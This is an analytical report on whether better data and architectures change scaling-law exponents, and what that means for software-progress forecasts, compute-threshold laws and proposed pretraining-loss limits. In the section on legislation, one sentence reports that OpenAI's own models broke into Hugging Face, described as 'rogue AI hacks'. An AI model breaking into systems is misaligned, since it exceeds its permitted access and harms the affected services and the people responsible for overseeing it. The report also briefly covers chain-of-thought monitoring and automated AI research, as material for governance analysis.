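| Retrieval on Flickr30K | 0.19 | 0.10 |

WIT-400M had steeper curves for classification and LAION had steeper curves for retrieval, so neither dataset was better overall. Cherti and colleagues suggest that this pattern comes from how each dataset was selected. LAION's creators used an OpenAI model to keep images that closely matched their captions, which may have made the data especially suitable for retrieval.

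The slopes are weaker evidence about exponents, because only three OpenAI models were available and the fits don't include an error floor. If the floors were 11% and 5%, a common exponent of 0.20 would produce apparent slopes of 0.11 and 0.16 at an error of 25%. The training distribution clearly affected performance on each task, but it may have changed the floors instead of the exponents.

A later study, *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025), compared CLIP with MaMMUT on three public datasets and included a floor in its scaling fits. MaMMUT learns to write captions as well as match them to images. The study tuned each training run and limited how often it repeated data. CLIP was better with less compute, but MaMMUT overtook it between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations on all three datasets, for both classification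 and retrieval.

MaMMUT's advantage therefore grew with scale over the measured range. The crossing doesn't prove that its exponent is higher, because the fitted floors could also differ. MaMMUT also changes both the training task and the architecture, so its advantage may not come from architecture alone. SigLIP, which makes a smaller change by replacing the softmax in CLIP's training loss with a sigmoid, had a curve much like CLIP's.

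In this experiment, the same design had the better scaling curve on every dataset, but the best dataset could depend on the test. DataComp, a filtered public collection, scaled better than a newer version of LAION for classification but not for retrieval. A third dataset, DFN, was better for both, but its filter was built with a model trained on ImageNet and MS-COCO, the same sources as the two tests. Nezhurina and colleagues also did fewer and smaller runs on DFN.

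### Seven years of recipes and datasets

The experiment that compared language-model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 is closer to the original question. It used one recipe and one collection for each year and trained every combination at about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. The compute-equivalent gains of 12.0 times from data and 3.7 times from recipes come from scaling curves that extend to 10¹⁹ operations. The recipes include optimizers and training settings, so the 3.7 times gain doesn't measure the effect of architecture alone.

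At the one budget where every combination was trained, adding one effect for the recipe and one for the data explained 88% of the variance in benchmark scores, so most improvements didn't depend on a particular pairing. Each combination had only one run, so the remaining 12% combines real interactions with noise. Because this result comes from a single budget, it is compatible with either factor changing an exponent.

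Even if data and architecture affect scores independently, their compute gains don't necessarily multiply. The separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 times would multiply to 44 times, but the researchers' joint estimate of 1.57 times per year comes to only about 15 times over six years. The gap may exist partly because the improvements overlap. Scale could also explain some of it, because the newest combination matches the old score in a much smaller run, where a better recipe may help less.

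It is unclear whether the gains widen with compute. The curves cover a hundredfold range of compute, and benchmark noise makes small changes in slope hard to detect. The GPT-NeoX recipe, for instance, did better than the 2019 recipe on benchmarks at smaller compute budgets but worse at 10¹⁹ operations, even though GPT-NeoX had the lower loss on held-out text.

The researchers argue that data gains may shrink in larger models because poor text harms these models less and because strict filtering forces long runs to repeat the text that remains. Mohri's experiments support both reasons. Recipe gains may instead grow with scale, because many improvements keep large networks stable or let them handle long passages, and these benefits hardly matter in a small run.

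The choice of baseline could bias the result in the opposite direction. The 2019 collection has only about 9 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10¹⁹ operations uses about 6 billion tokens, but one of 10²¹ uses 58 billion and would have to go through the collection more than six times. Newer data would then gain an increasing advantage because there is more of it. Testing whether quality itself changes the exponent would require comparing collections large enough to avoid repetition.

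The test may also have inflated the data gain, because the 2025 collection was built using a classifier trained to select text that improves model performance. The gain from the same collection could be very different on a test of programming or long documents.

### Reconciling the results

The disagreement arises partly because "data quality" covers different kinds of interventions. In translation, filtering and random errors in the source text changed how much each example was worth without clearly changing the exponent, while systematic errors from a generator lowered it. QualityPajama's filters did shift the fitted β, but the fitted floors were unstable, so this is weaker evidence than a clear change in a controlled comparison. "Architecture" also covers different kinds of changes. Changing the shape of a translation model did not change the exponent, whereas adding a captioning task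 made an image model's advantage grow with scale.

The range of scale also matters, because limited capacity and repeated data can flatten a curve without changing the exponent that applied before. Liu and Gore argue for fixed exponents but call this a hypothesis that still needs full verification. These comparisons don't settle it, because they rarely cover enough scale to distinguish a temporary bend from a lasting change.

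The translation results look more consistent than the image results because of the tests used. In translation, most of the 14 additional test sets gave similar data exponents, probably because they all required the same basic skill. Image classification and retrieval make different demands, so a dataset can be better for one and worse for the other. General-purpose language models are more like the image case, which makes it hard to assign a dataset a single exponent for "quality".

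None of these studies fitted α and β separately for every combination of several architectures and datasets on a common test. A study with even two architectures and two large datasets would be informative if its runs varied model size and token count independently.

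## What does the answer change for capability forecasts?

Forecasters often estimate a future training run's effective compute, which is the compute it will use multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. If that gain is tenfold, a run of 10²⁶ operations counts as 10²⁷ operations under the old training recipe, and the forecaster reads the expected loss or ability off the old recipe's curve. This method works if better algorithms and data change only the constant, but if they change the exponent, the right multiplier depends on the size of the run.

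### One multiplier for every scale

Suppose the old recipe's reducible loss is K·C^(−γ). Multiplying compute by m gives

K·(mC)^(−γ) = (K·m^(−γ))·C^(−γ)

The effective-compute multiplier lowers the scaling law's coefficient without changing its exponent, so it is valid only if the old and new curves are parallel on a log-log plot. If the new recipe changes the exponent from γ to γ′, the correct multiplier is proportional to C^((γ′−γ)/γ), where C is compute, so a value measured at one scale is wrong at every other scale.

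The error can be large because researchers measure most gains in small experiments. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured a 12.0-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from model recipes at 10¹⁹ operations, while a frontier run can use 10²⁶. The table extends both gains to that scale, assuming the old recipe has a compute exponent of 0.15 and that gains on benchmarks carry over to loss.

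| Compute exponent with the improvement | Data gain at 10²⁶ | Recipe gain at 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (gain shrinks) | 4.1× | 1.3× |
| 0.15 (gain stays the same) | 12× | 3.7× |
| 0.16 (gain grows) | 35× | 11× |

With an exponent difference of 0.01 in either direction, the data gain could be anywhere from 4 to 35 times. If software efficiency triples every year, that range amounts to about two years of progress. The experiment could easily have missed a difference this small because it covered a narrow range of compute. The ranking could also reverse if the data gain shrinks and the recipe gain grows at these rates. Recipes would then overtake data at about 7 × 10²² operations, well below the compute used to train frontier models.

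### Estimates from past models

The best-known estimate of software progress comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues took published results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the Chinchilla law in which parameters and tokens become more effective each year. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, close to a threefold efficiency gain per year. They also let the exponents vary over time and found little sign of change.

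That result supports a single multiplier, but a changed exponent is hard to detect in observational data. Developers usually train their largest models with their newest recipes, so compute and software improve together. Also, few models have both public training details and a comparable public loss.

In a 2026 review of software progress, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, collected this estimate and later ones, including a second analysis by Ho and colleagues, one by Scher, and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. The 2024 analysis covers only pretraining, while the others include some gains from later training.

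| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher, 2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |

The review estimates the current rate at about 10 times per year once later training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Over three years, this compounds to about 1,000 times, with a range of 8 to 125,000 times. A forecast that uses only the central estimate omits most of its uncertainty.

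Some of the width comes from sparse data. One method picks a level of ability and tracks the least compute that any model needed to reach it. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, a fivefold gain each month compounds to 5¹², or about 244 million times, per year.

The statistical methods have a different weakness. An earlier paper by the same author assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any date. Parker Whitfill objected that laboratories differ, and that the true growth rate could be as low as a ninth of the paper's estimate. The bias can go either way. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best software, the model attributes some of the gains from software to compute and underestimates progress. It overestimates progress if laboratories with little compute have the best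 software.

The review also argues that new algorithms alone are unlikely to explain a tenfold efficiency gain every year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs and appeared almost six years apart, so that rate would make DeepSeek-V3's design about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. The review suggests that better data accounts for much of the gain, and that a few algorithms became more valuable as training runs grew. For the latest progress, it considers better data the more likely explanation, because abilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute.

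### Progress depends on the reference recipe

A single change in the scaling exponent can look like a series of inventions. Suppose there have been no useful new ideas since the modern transformer, but training compute grows fourfold every year. An analyst measures software progress by how much compute an older recipe would need to match each year's best model. With the exponents Gundlach's team measured, the result depends on which older recipe the analyst chooses.

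| Reference recipe | Apparent software progress per year |
|---|---|
| One-layer LSTM | 1.7× |
| 2017-style transformer | 1.06× |
| Modern transformer | None |

Measured against the LSTM, efficiency appears to grow by 70% a year, although only the size of the training runs changes. The growth is exponential as long as compute grows exponentially, which is the pattern forecasters expect from continual invention.

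Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* examines how the efficiency gains projected by Gundlach's team depend on scale. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency at the frontier rose 21,400-fold relative to the LSTM, doubling about every seven months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ operations, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, so progress since then has been far slower at that fixed scale.

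Both numbers rest on the small experiments and long extrapolation described earlier, and neither is a general rate of software progress. A forecaster can use a frontier estimate if training compute keeps growing at close to its past rate. If that growth slows, the estimate is too high, because it includes gains that came from making the runs larger. If compute growth speeds up, the estimate is too low, because the software multiplier should then rise faster too.

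Forethought argues that Gundlach's team may have understated the effect by treating the gain from mixture-of-experts models as constant. It cites *Towards Greater Leverage*, which found that the gain grows with compute, and a second estimate that also grows with compute and reaches 20-fold at 10²⁰ operations.

### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

Public data on frontier models rarely include their pretraining loss. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, released some on November 22, 2026, and argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models by this loss and use it to inform shared safety standards. OpenAI tested 13 base models, which have finished pretraining but not the later stages of training, and used the same held-out sample of its own code for all of them.

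Researchers at METR, which evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the losses. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times faster. METR now puts the speedup at 4 to 10 times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

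The break looks like the kind of change that a better exponent would produce, but the horizontal axis is time rather than compute. If L = E + K·C^(−γ) and the floor stays fixed, the speed at which loss falls is

−dL/dt = (L − E) · [γ · d(ln C)/dt − d(ln K)/dt + ln C · dγ/dt]

The terms in brackets represent growing compute, a falling coefficient and a rising exponent. Better data can act through either of the last two. Suppose the reducible loss on OpenAI's test was 0.5 nats and fell by 0.156 in a year, or 31%. If the compute exponent started at 0.15, any one of these changes would be enough:

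- Training compute grows 12-fold.
- The coefficient falls by 31%.
- The exponent rises from 0.150 to 0.173, if the old and new curves meet at 10¹⁹ operations and the run uses 10²⁶.

The calculation is sensitive to the loss floor. If the reducible loss were 1 nat instead of 0.5, the same fall would take only 3.1 times the compute.

The simplest explanation for the break is that OpenAI resumed scaling after a pause. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then combined its accumulated research with a backlog of available compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the product of two years of research, and the timing matches the break. The loss data also fit this account. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the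 Vase, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses though they appeared almost three years apart, while GPT-4.5, a larger model, scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. If gw is right, extending the new slope for several years would mistake a period of catching up for a lasting trend.

Software may have improved before 2026 even if the loss stayed flat, because a developer can use a better recipe to reach the old loss with a smaller model that is cheaper to run. The graph doesn't show that kind of progress unless it includes the models' sizes and training compute.

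The test may have exaggerated the break. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected loss would hide some of the progress made in 2024 and make the early slope too flat. The tokenizer change came too early to cause the fall in 2026. The held-out sample is also small, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact.

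A change in the training data could also explain the curve. The test consists of code, so a training mix with more code could lower this loss without improving the prediction of ordinary prose. The curve would then reflect a better match between training and test data rather than a better exponent. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains.

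Anthropic's own loss curve, published on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), offers a partial check. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and that OpenAI's sharper break may partly reflect its flatter curve before then. This supports a pause at OpenAI as part of the explanation, but a milder acceleration at both companies would suggest that something more general also changed. The companies used different test data, so the sizes of their slopes aren't comparable.

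Raschka asks for a plot of the same losses against training compute, which is the most useful missing graph. If the models before and after the break lie on one line, growing compute explains the change. If the newer models lie below that line, software improved, but the graph can't show whether the improvement came from the coefficient or the exponent, because each model uses a different training recipe and gives only one point on that recipe's curve.

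To separate those possibilities, OpenAI would have to train a series of smaller models with the 2025 recipe and another with the 2026 recipe, varying model size and token count. Parallel curves would suggest a lower coefficient, while a widening gap would suggest a higher exponent or a lower floor. Training models with the new recipe on the old data, and with the old recipe on the new data, would show how much of the change came from the data and how much from the rest of the recipe. Measuring loss in bits per byte on both prose and code would show whether the improvement was general.

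### From loss to ability

Even a perfect forecast of loss would not fully predict what a model can do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined published results on individual tasks and found that performance followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. A training recipe with a better loss exponent may therefore have a large advantage on some tasks and no visible advantage on others.

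Averages over many tasks behave more regularly than scores on single tasks, so forecasters often use a combined index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Its trend depends heavily on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, and much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

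According to Epoch AI, the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. At the slower rate, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 would take more than three and a half years to close. A forecast based on pretraining loss would have missed this gain, because the loss hardly changed.

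The opposite mismatch also occurs. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, yet neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR shows a break at that time. As a possible explanation, according to Techkoll, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, for example to reason through a problem. Improvements in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss stays flat. If OpenAI's progress before 2026 came mainly from longer reasoning and its later progress more from pretraining, the index could rise steadily throughout. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis, and confirming it would require a measure of each skill.

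Forecasters therefore need a separate estimate for reinforcement learning, whose scaling is much less well understood. The exponents measured in pretraining are little help in making one. Forethought suspects that the gains from reinforcement learning grow with scale, because a model has to solve some problems before it can learn from its successes, and because small models seem to level off sooner. But no published curve shows the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning over a wide range of budgets.

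### Would fixed compute slow automated research?

The distinction between exponents and constants matters most in forecasts of what happens once AI systems can do AI research. Better software would make the systems better at research, which would lead to further software improvements. Some forecasters expect this loop to produce very rapid progress without new hardware, a scenario they call a software intelligence explosion.

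Some forecasters' models depend on r, the return on research. Each doubling of the total research effort so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. In these models, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. Forecasters often estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

Scale-dependent gains weaken the case for an intelligence explosion because measured efficiency growth includes gains that came from larger training runs. If compute is fixed, an algorithm that works better at scale keeps its benefit at the current scale, but that benefit stops growing. The Epoch AI review finds that existing models of the explosion leave out this dependence and so overstate the return on research. It also argues that the rate of software progress many of them assume, 3 times per year,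 is too low.

These corrections have opposite effects on r and may be of similar size. Raising the annual rate from 3 to 10 times multiplies the growth rate, and therefore r, by 2.1. Lengthening the doubling time from 7 to 13 months, as in Forethought's comparison, cuts r by almost half. The figures come from different data, so it would be rash to conclude that the effects cancel, but both are too large to ignore.

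Tom Davidson of Forethought argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that the correction for scale is much smaller in practice. AI companies compare a new model with last year's recipe, not with an LSTM, so compute grows little between the two. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old recipe would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, a gain of 3.3 times. If the company uses the new recipe with only 10²⁵ operations, the old one needs 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it, a gain of 2.5 times.

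In that example, the corrected growth rate is about a quarter lower, which would reduce an r of 1.2 to 0.9. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty in r, but it is enough to move an estimate across the threshold. The actual correction depends on measurements that companies haven't published, and Davidson asks them to release the results of training with new recipes at the previous year's scale.

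If better data improves the exponent, gains from data also depend on scale, and fixed compute would hold back data research as well as algorithm research. If better data mostly lowers the coefficient, automated researchers could keep improving data without larger training runs. The Epoch AI review raises the possibility that better reinforcement learning environments could be enough to sustain an intelligence explosion. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, notes that many past improvements in pretraining data look like changes that automated researchers could find by trial and error.

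Trial and error still takes compute, and small trials can mislead. Mohri's experiments showed that a filter can help a small model and hurt a large one. An algorithm that helps only at scale may also look useless in a small test. A researcher who worked on GPT-4.5 has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Automated researchers with fixed compute could run many small experiments or a few large ones, but the small ones are less informative because results can change with scale.

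Past progress at a fixed scale may also be a poor guide to what remains undiscovered. Forethought points out that larger budgets make new kinds of algorithms worth using. Automated researchers with enough compute for runs of 10²⁷ or 10³² operations could find improvements that nobody would have noticed at 10¹⁸, so progress at constant compute could be faster than in the past. There is no data on those scales yet. The Epoch AI review predicts that compute will be a strong bottleneck, but still gives about a 15% chance of something like a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year.

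## What does the answer change for rules based on training compute?

Several laws place extra duties on developers whose models used more than a fixed amount of training compute. As data and algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold starts to exclude models as capable as those legislators meant to cover. How legislators should adjust the threshold depends on whether the efficiency gain is the same at every compute budget. A limit on pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November 2026, avoids that question but raises others.

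### Why laws count operations

Legislators care about what a model can do, but nobody can test that before the model is trained. A developer can calculate its training compute in advance from the model's size and the number of training tokens, and an outsider can estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the run. Few organizations have the chips to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, which takes about 32,000 of them if each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy 40% of the time.

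Rules based on training compute also rely on scaling laws, which imply that more compute predictably lowers loss. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observes that most rules for advanced AI assume that larger pretraining runs are the path to greater capability. He warned that pretraining might be reaching its limits as companies turned to models that reason at length before answering. Pretraining loss fell faster during 2026, which is evidence against such a limit, but reasoning models did weaken the link between training compute and capability.

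| Law | Compute line (operations) | Who has the main duties | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Duties have applied since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Developers above the line with over $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | Developers above the line with over $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

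Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". The provider can contest this, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include the quality or size of its dataset. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

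American compute thresholds mainly determine who has to disclose what. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). If such a law covers a harmless model, the developer has some paperwork to do, so a threshold that is somewhat too low does limited damage.

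These laws can also change. The Commission may amend the EU threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware, without a new act of parliament. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the legislature decides whether to adopt them. After OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, the company asked for a stronger SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-in.

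### Three ways a gain can move the line

Suppose legislators set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations because of the models that the training recipe of the day produced with that much compute. A new recipe then appears that, at 10²⁶ operations, performs as well as the old one would with ten times the compute. This gain could be the same at every budget, or it could double or halve with each tenfold increase in compute. The last column gives the compute the new recipe needs to match the old recipe at 10²⁶ operations.

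| Gain | At 10²⁴ | At 10²⁵ | At 10²⁶ | At 10²⁷ | Compute to match the old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same at every budget | 10× | 10× | 10× | 10× | 10²⁵ |
| Grows with compute | 2.5× | 5× | 10× | 20× | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Shrinks with compute | 40× | 20× | 10× | 5× | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

With a scale-invariant gain, every developer who has the recipe gets ten times the effective compute. Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would make it correspond to the same effective compute as before, and legislators could schedule such reductions in advance. If efficiency triples every year, the threshold should fall to 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. But the rate is uncertain, and Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50 times per year would put the threshold after two years anywhere from 2.5 × 10²⁵ down to 4 × 10²². A law meant to cover only the leading developers would need to raise its threshold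 instead, since their training runs tend to grow.

A gain that grows with compute favors the largest developers. A developer with 10²⁷ operations has 1,000 times the effective compute of one with 10²⁴ under the old recipe, and 8,000 times under the new one. Small models improve little, and a threshold at 10²⁵ operations would cover some that are weaker than the models the law originally targeted. Mixture-of-experts designs may produce gains that grow with compute, as the switch from LSTMs to transformers seems to have done.

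If the gain shrinks with compute, the same gap narrows from 1,000-fold to 125-fold. A regulator who measures the gain at the frontier and lowers the threshold tenfold will miss every model between 3.7 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, though each is at least as capable as the old model. Training a model at the lower end of that range in 90 days takes about 1,200 chips, compared with 32,000 for the old model. Some data gains may shrink with compute, since filtering helped small models more than large ones in Mohri's experiments. Capability would then spread below the threshold faster than trends among frontier models suggest.

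These are large changes of slope. If the old compute exponent is 0.15, doubling the gain with every tenfold increase in compute requires a new exponent of about 0.195. With a new exponent of 0.14 or 0.16, the matching compute would be 8.5 × 10²⁴ or 1.2 × 10²⁵, and a regulator could ignore the difference. The exponent matters much more when researchers measure the gain far from the legal line, as Patel and Han did at 10¹⁹ operations. A few measurements near 10²⁵ would therefore help a regulator set the line more than a precise theory of the exponent would.

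### Data can be copied and compute cannot

The three cases assume that developers of every size have the new recipe. How soon they get it may matter more than the exponent. Ten trillion tokens of text, at four bytes each, take up 40 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Anyone with a copy benefits from the filtering and rewriting without repeating that work, which may have taken a laboratory a great deal of compute. Many developers can use the same text at once, which they can't do with a chip. Text distilled from a stronger model spreads in a similar way, because customers can collect the model's answers and train on them.

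Algorithms also spread through papers, code and people who change jobs. Companies now keep their best datasets and methods secret, which slows the spread of both. But a secret dataset, unlike a chip cluster, can spread all at once if someone leaks or steals it.

Laws differ on whether they count the compute used to generate synthetic training data. The EU AI Act's recitals include it in a model's training compute. California's definition lists the original training run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but doesn't mention generating data. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10²⁵ operations to generate training text and 8 × 10²⁵ to train on it. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ if generating the text counts, which is above California's threshold, but the training alone is below it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before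 later amendments, took another approach by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two effects of better compute efficiency. The access effect is that more actors can gain access to a given capability, and the performance effect is that each actor can get more from the compute it has. They expect the developers with the most compute to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and smaller actors to follow as efficiency improves. Oversight of the largest developers therefore gives society some warning, so it can prepare defenses before a dangerous capability spreads.

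The length of that warning depends on the kind of gain. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a run of 10²⁶ operations and a smaller group is limited to 10²⁴. With a steady tenfold gain per year, the group catches up in two years; with a threefold gain, it takes a little over four. If gains are larger at small budgets, or the group obtains a copy of the leader's data, it catches up sooner in both cases.

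### The dispute over thresholds

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend using compute as a first filter. They argue that it is easy to measure, is available before training, correlates with capability and is hard to evade without giving up performance. But they call it a crude proxy for risk, and they don't want it to decide which safety measures a developer must take. A model above the threshold would get closer scrutiny, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, and the results would determine those measures.

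Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, considers compute thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models increasingly outperform much larger ones, which she attributes partly to better data. For example, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat the older Falcon with 180 billion. By the 6ND rule, Llama used about 7 × 10²³ training operations and Falcon about 4 × 10²⁴, five times as many. Hooker also points to techniques that improve a model after training, which a count of training operations largely misses. She recommends combining other measures of risk with thresholds that change as the distribution of current models changes.

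Heim and Koessler, like Hooker, expect the compute threshold to need updating, so the two positions are closer than their conclusions suggest. They disagree mostly about how much harm a crude filter does. A scale-invariant gain supports Heim and Koessler's position, because a single correction factor can fix the threshold. Scale-dependent gains strengthen Hooker's case, as do datasets that only some developers have, because two models trained with the same compute can then differ greatly.

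Recent evidence also favors Hooker. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, many of them with far fewer. These include models that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be above the EU's threshold but wouldn't count as a frontier model in California. Anthropic has urged legislators since June 2026 to lower the American threshold to 10²⁵.

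Some leading models may still be above the threshold. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user Vladimir Nesov notes that the disclosure is compatible with Anthropic's largest models using more than 10²⁶. He roughly estimates that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ and that newer methods give a threefold gain, so matching it would still take about 10²⁶.

backslashN is more worried about international agreements that would verify compliance by monitoring large chip clusters. Some of these plans allow developers to publish algorithmic advances, on the assumption that only monitored clusters are big enough to exploit them. If frontier training needs less compute than the planners assumed, smaller unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. A copied dataset would have the same effect.

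### A limit on loss

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity (the same quantity as loss) on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, according to a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). OpenAI's unreleased November model was at 0.732. If loss falls by 0.156 a year, the rate METR fitted for 2026, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four.

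A loss limit covers efficiency gains that a compute limit misses. Suppose developers set the limit at the loss that an old recipe, with a compute exponent of 0.15, reaches after 10²⁶ operations. A recipe with a 10% lower coefficient reaches that loss after about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. One with an exponent of 0.16, whose curve meets the old one at 10¹⁹ operations, reaches it after about 3.7 × 10²⁵. A cap of 10²⁶ operations would let developers train further with either new recipe, but the loss limit stops both at the same loss. Applying the loss limit doesn't require knowing whether better data changed the exponent or the constant. For the same reason, a METR employee quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase considers perplexity a better basis for pacing than compute alone.

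Loss also has advantages over benchmarks. It summarizes a broad range of abilities, doesn't max out as benchmarks do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. But a developer can calculate compute before training, whereas it knows the exact loss only once training is under way. It can forecast the loss from smaller runs, though the forecast is subject to the extrapolation errors of any fitted law.

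### Tokenizers and test text

OpenAI and Anthropic can't compare their published losses directly. Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens per word, as Davidmanheim points out, which lowers the loss per token and would make its models look closer to any fixed limit. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900 nats. If one tokenizer makes 1,200 tokens and the other 1,500, the losses per token are 0.75 and 0.60. A rule against losses below 0.70 per token would stop only the second model, even though both would have the same loss in bits per byte. Defenders of the proposal replied that adjusting for the tokenizer is easy, which is true for ordinary next-token models.

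The choice of test text is harder to correct for. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, so a developer that trains on less code could stay above the limit with a model that is just as capable in biology. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. It would need several kinds of text. It should probably also be secret, because developers under a limit would benefit from a worse score and could leave similar text out of their training data.

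### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer and was lead author on the 2020 scaling-law paper, welcomed the proposal but argued that basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks. The most serious is that loss ignores reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures he used, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last column applies a hypothetical limit of 0.89.

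| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Under a limit of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Blocked |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |

The limit would block GPT-4.5 and allow two models that are more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also differed in capability despite having the same loss of 0.279, with scores rising from 130 to 140.5. Pachocki acknowledges that his measure omits progress outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a loss limit would come too late.

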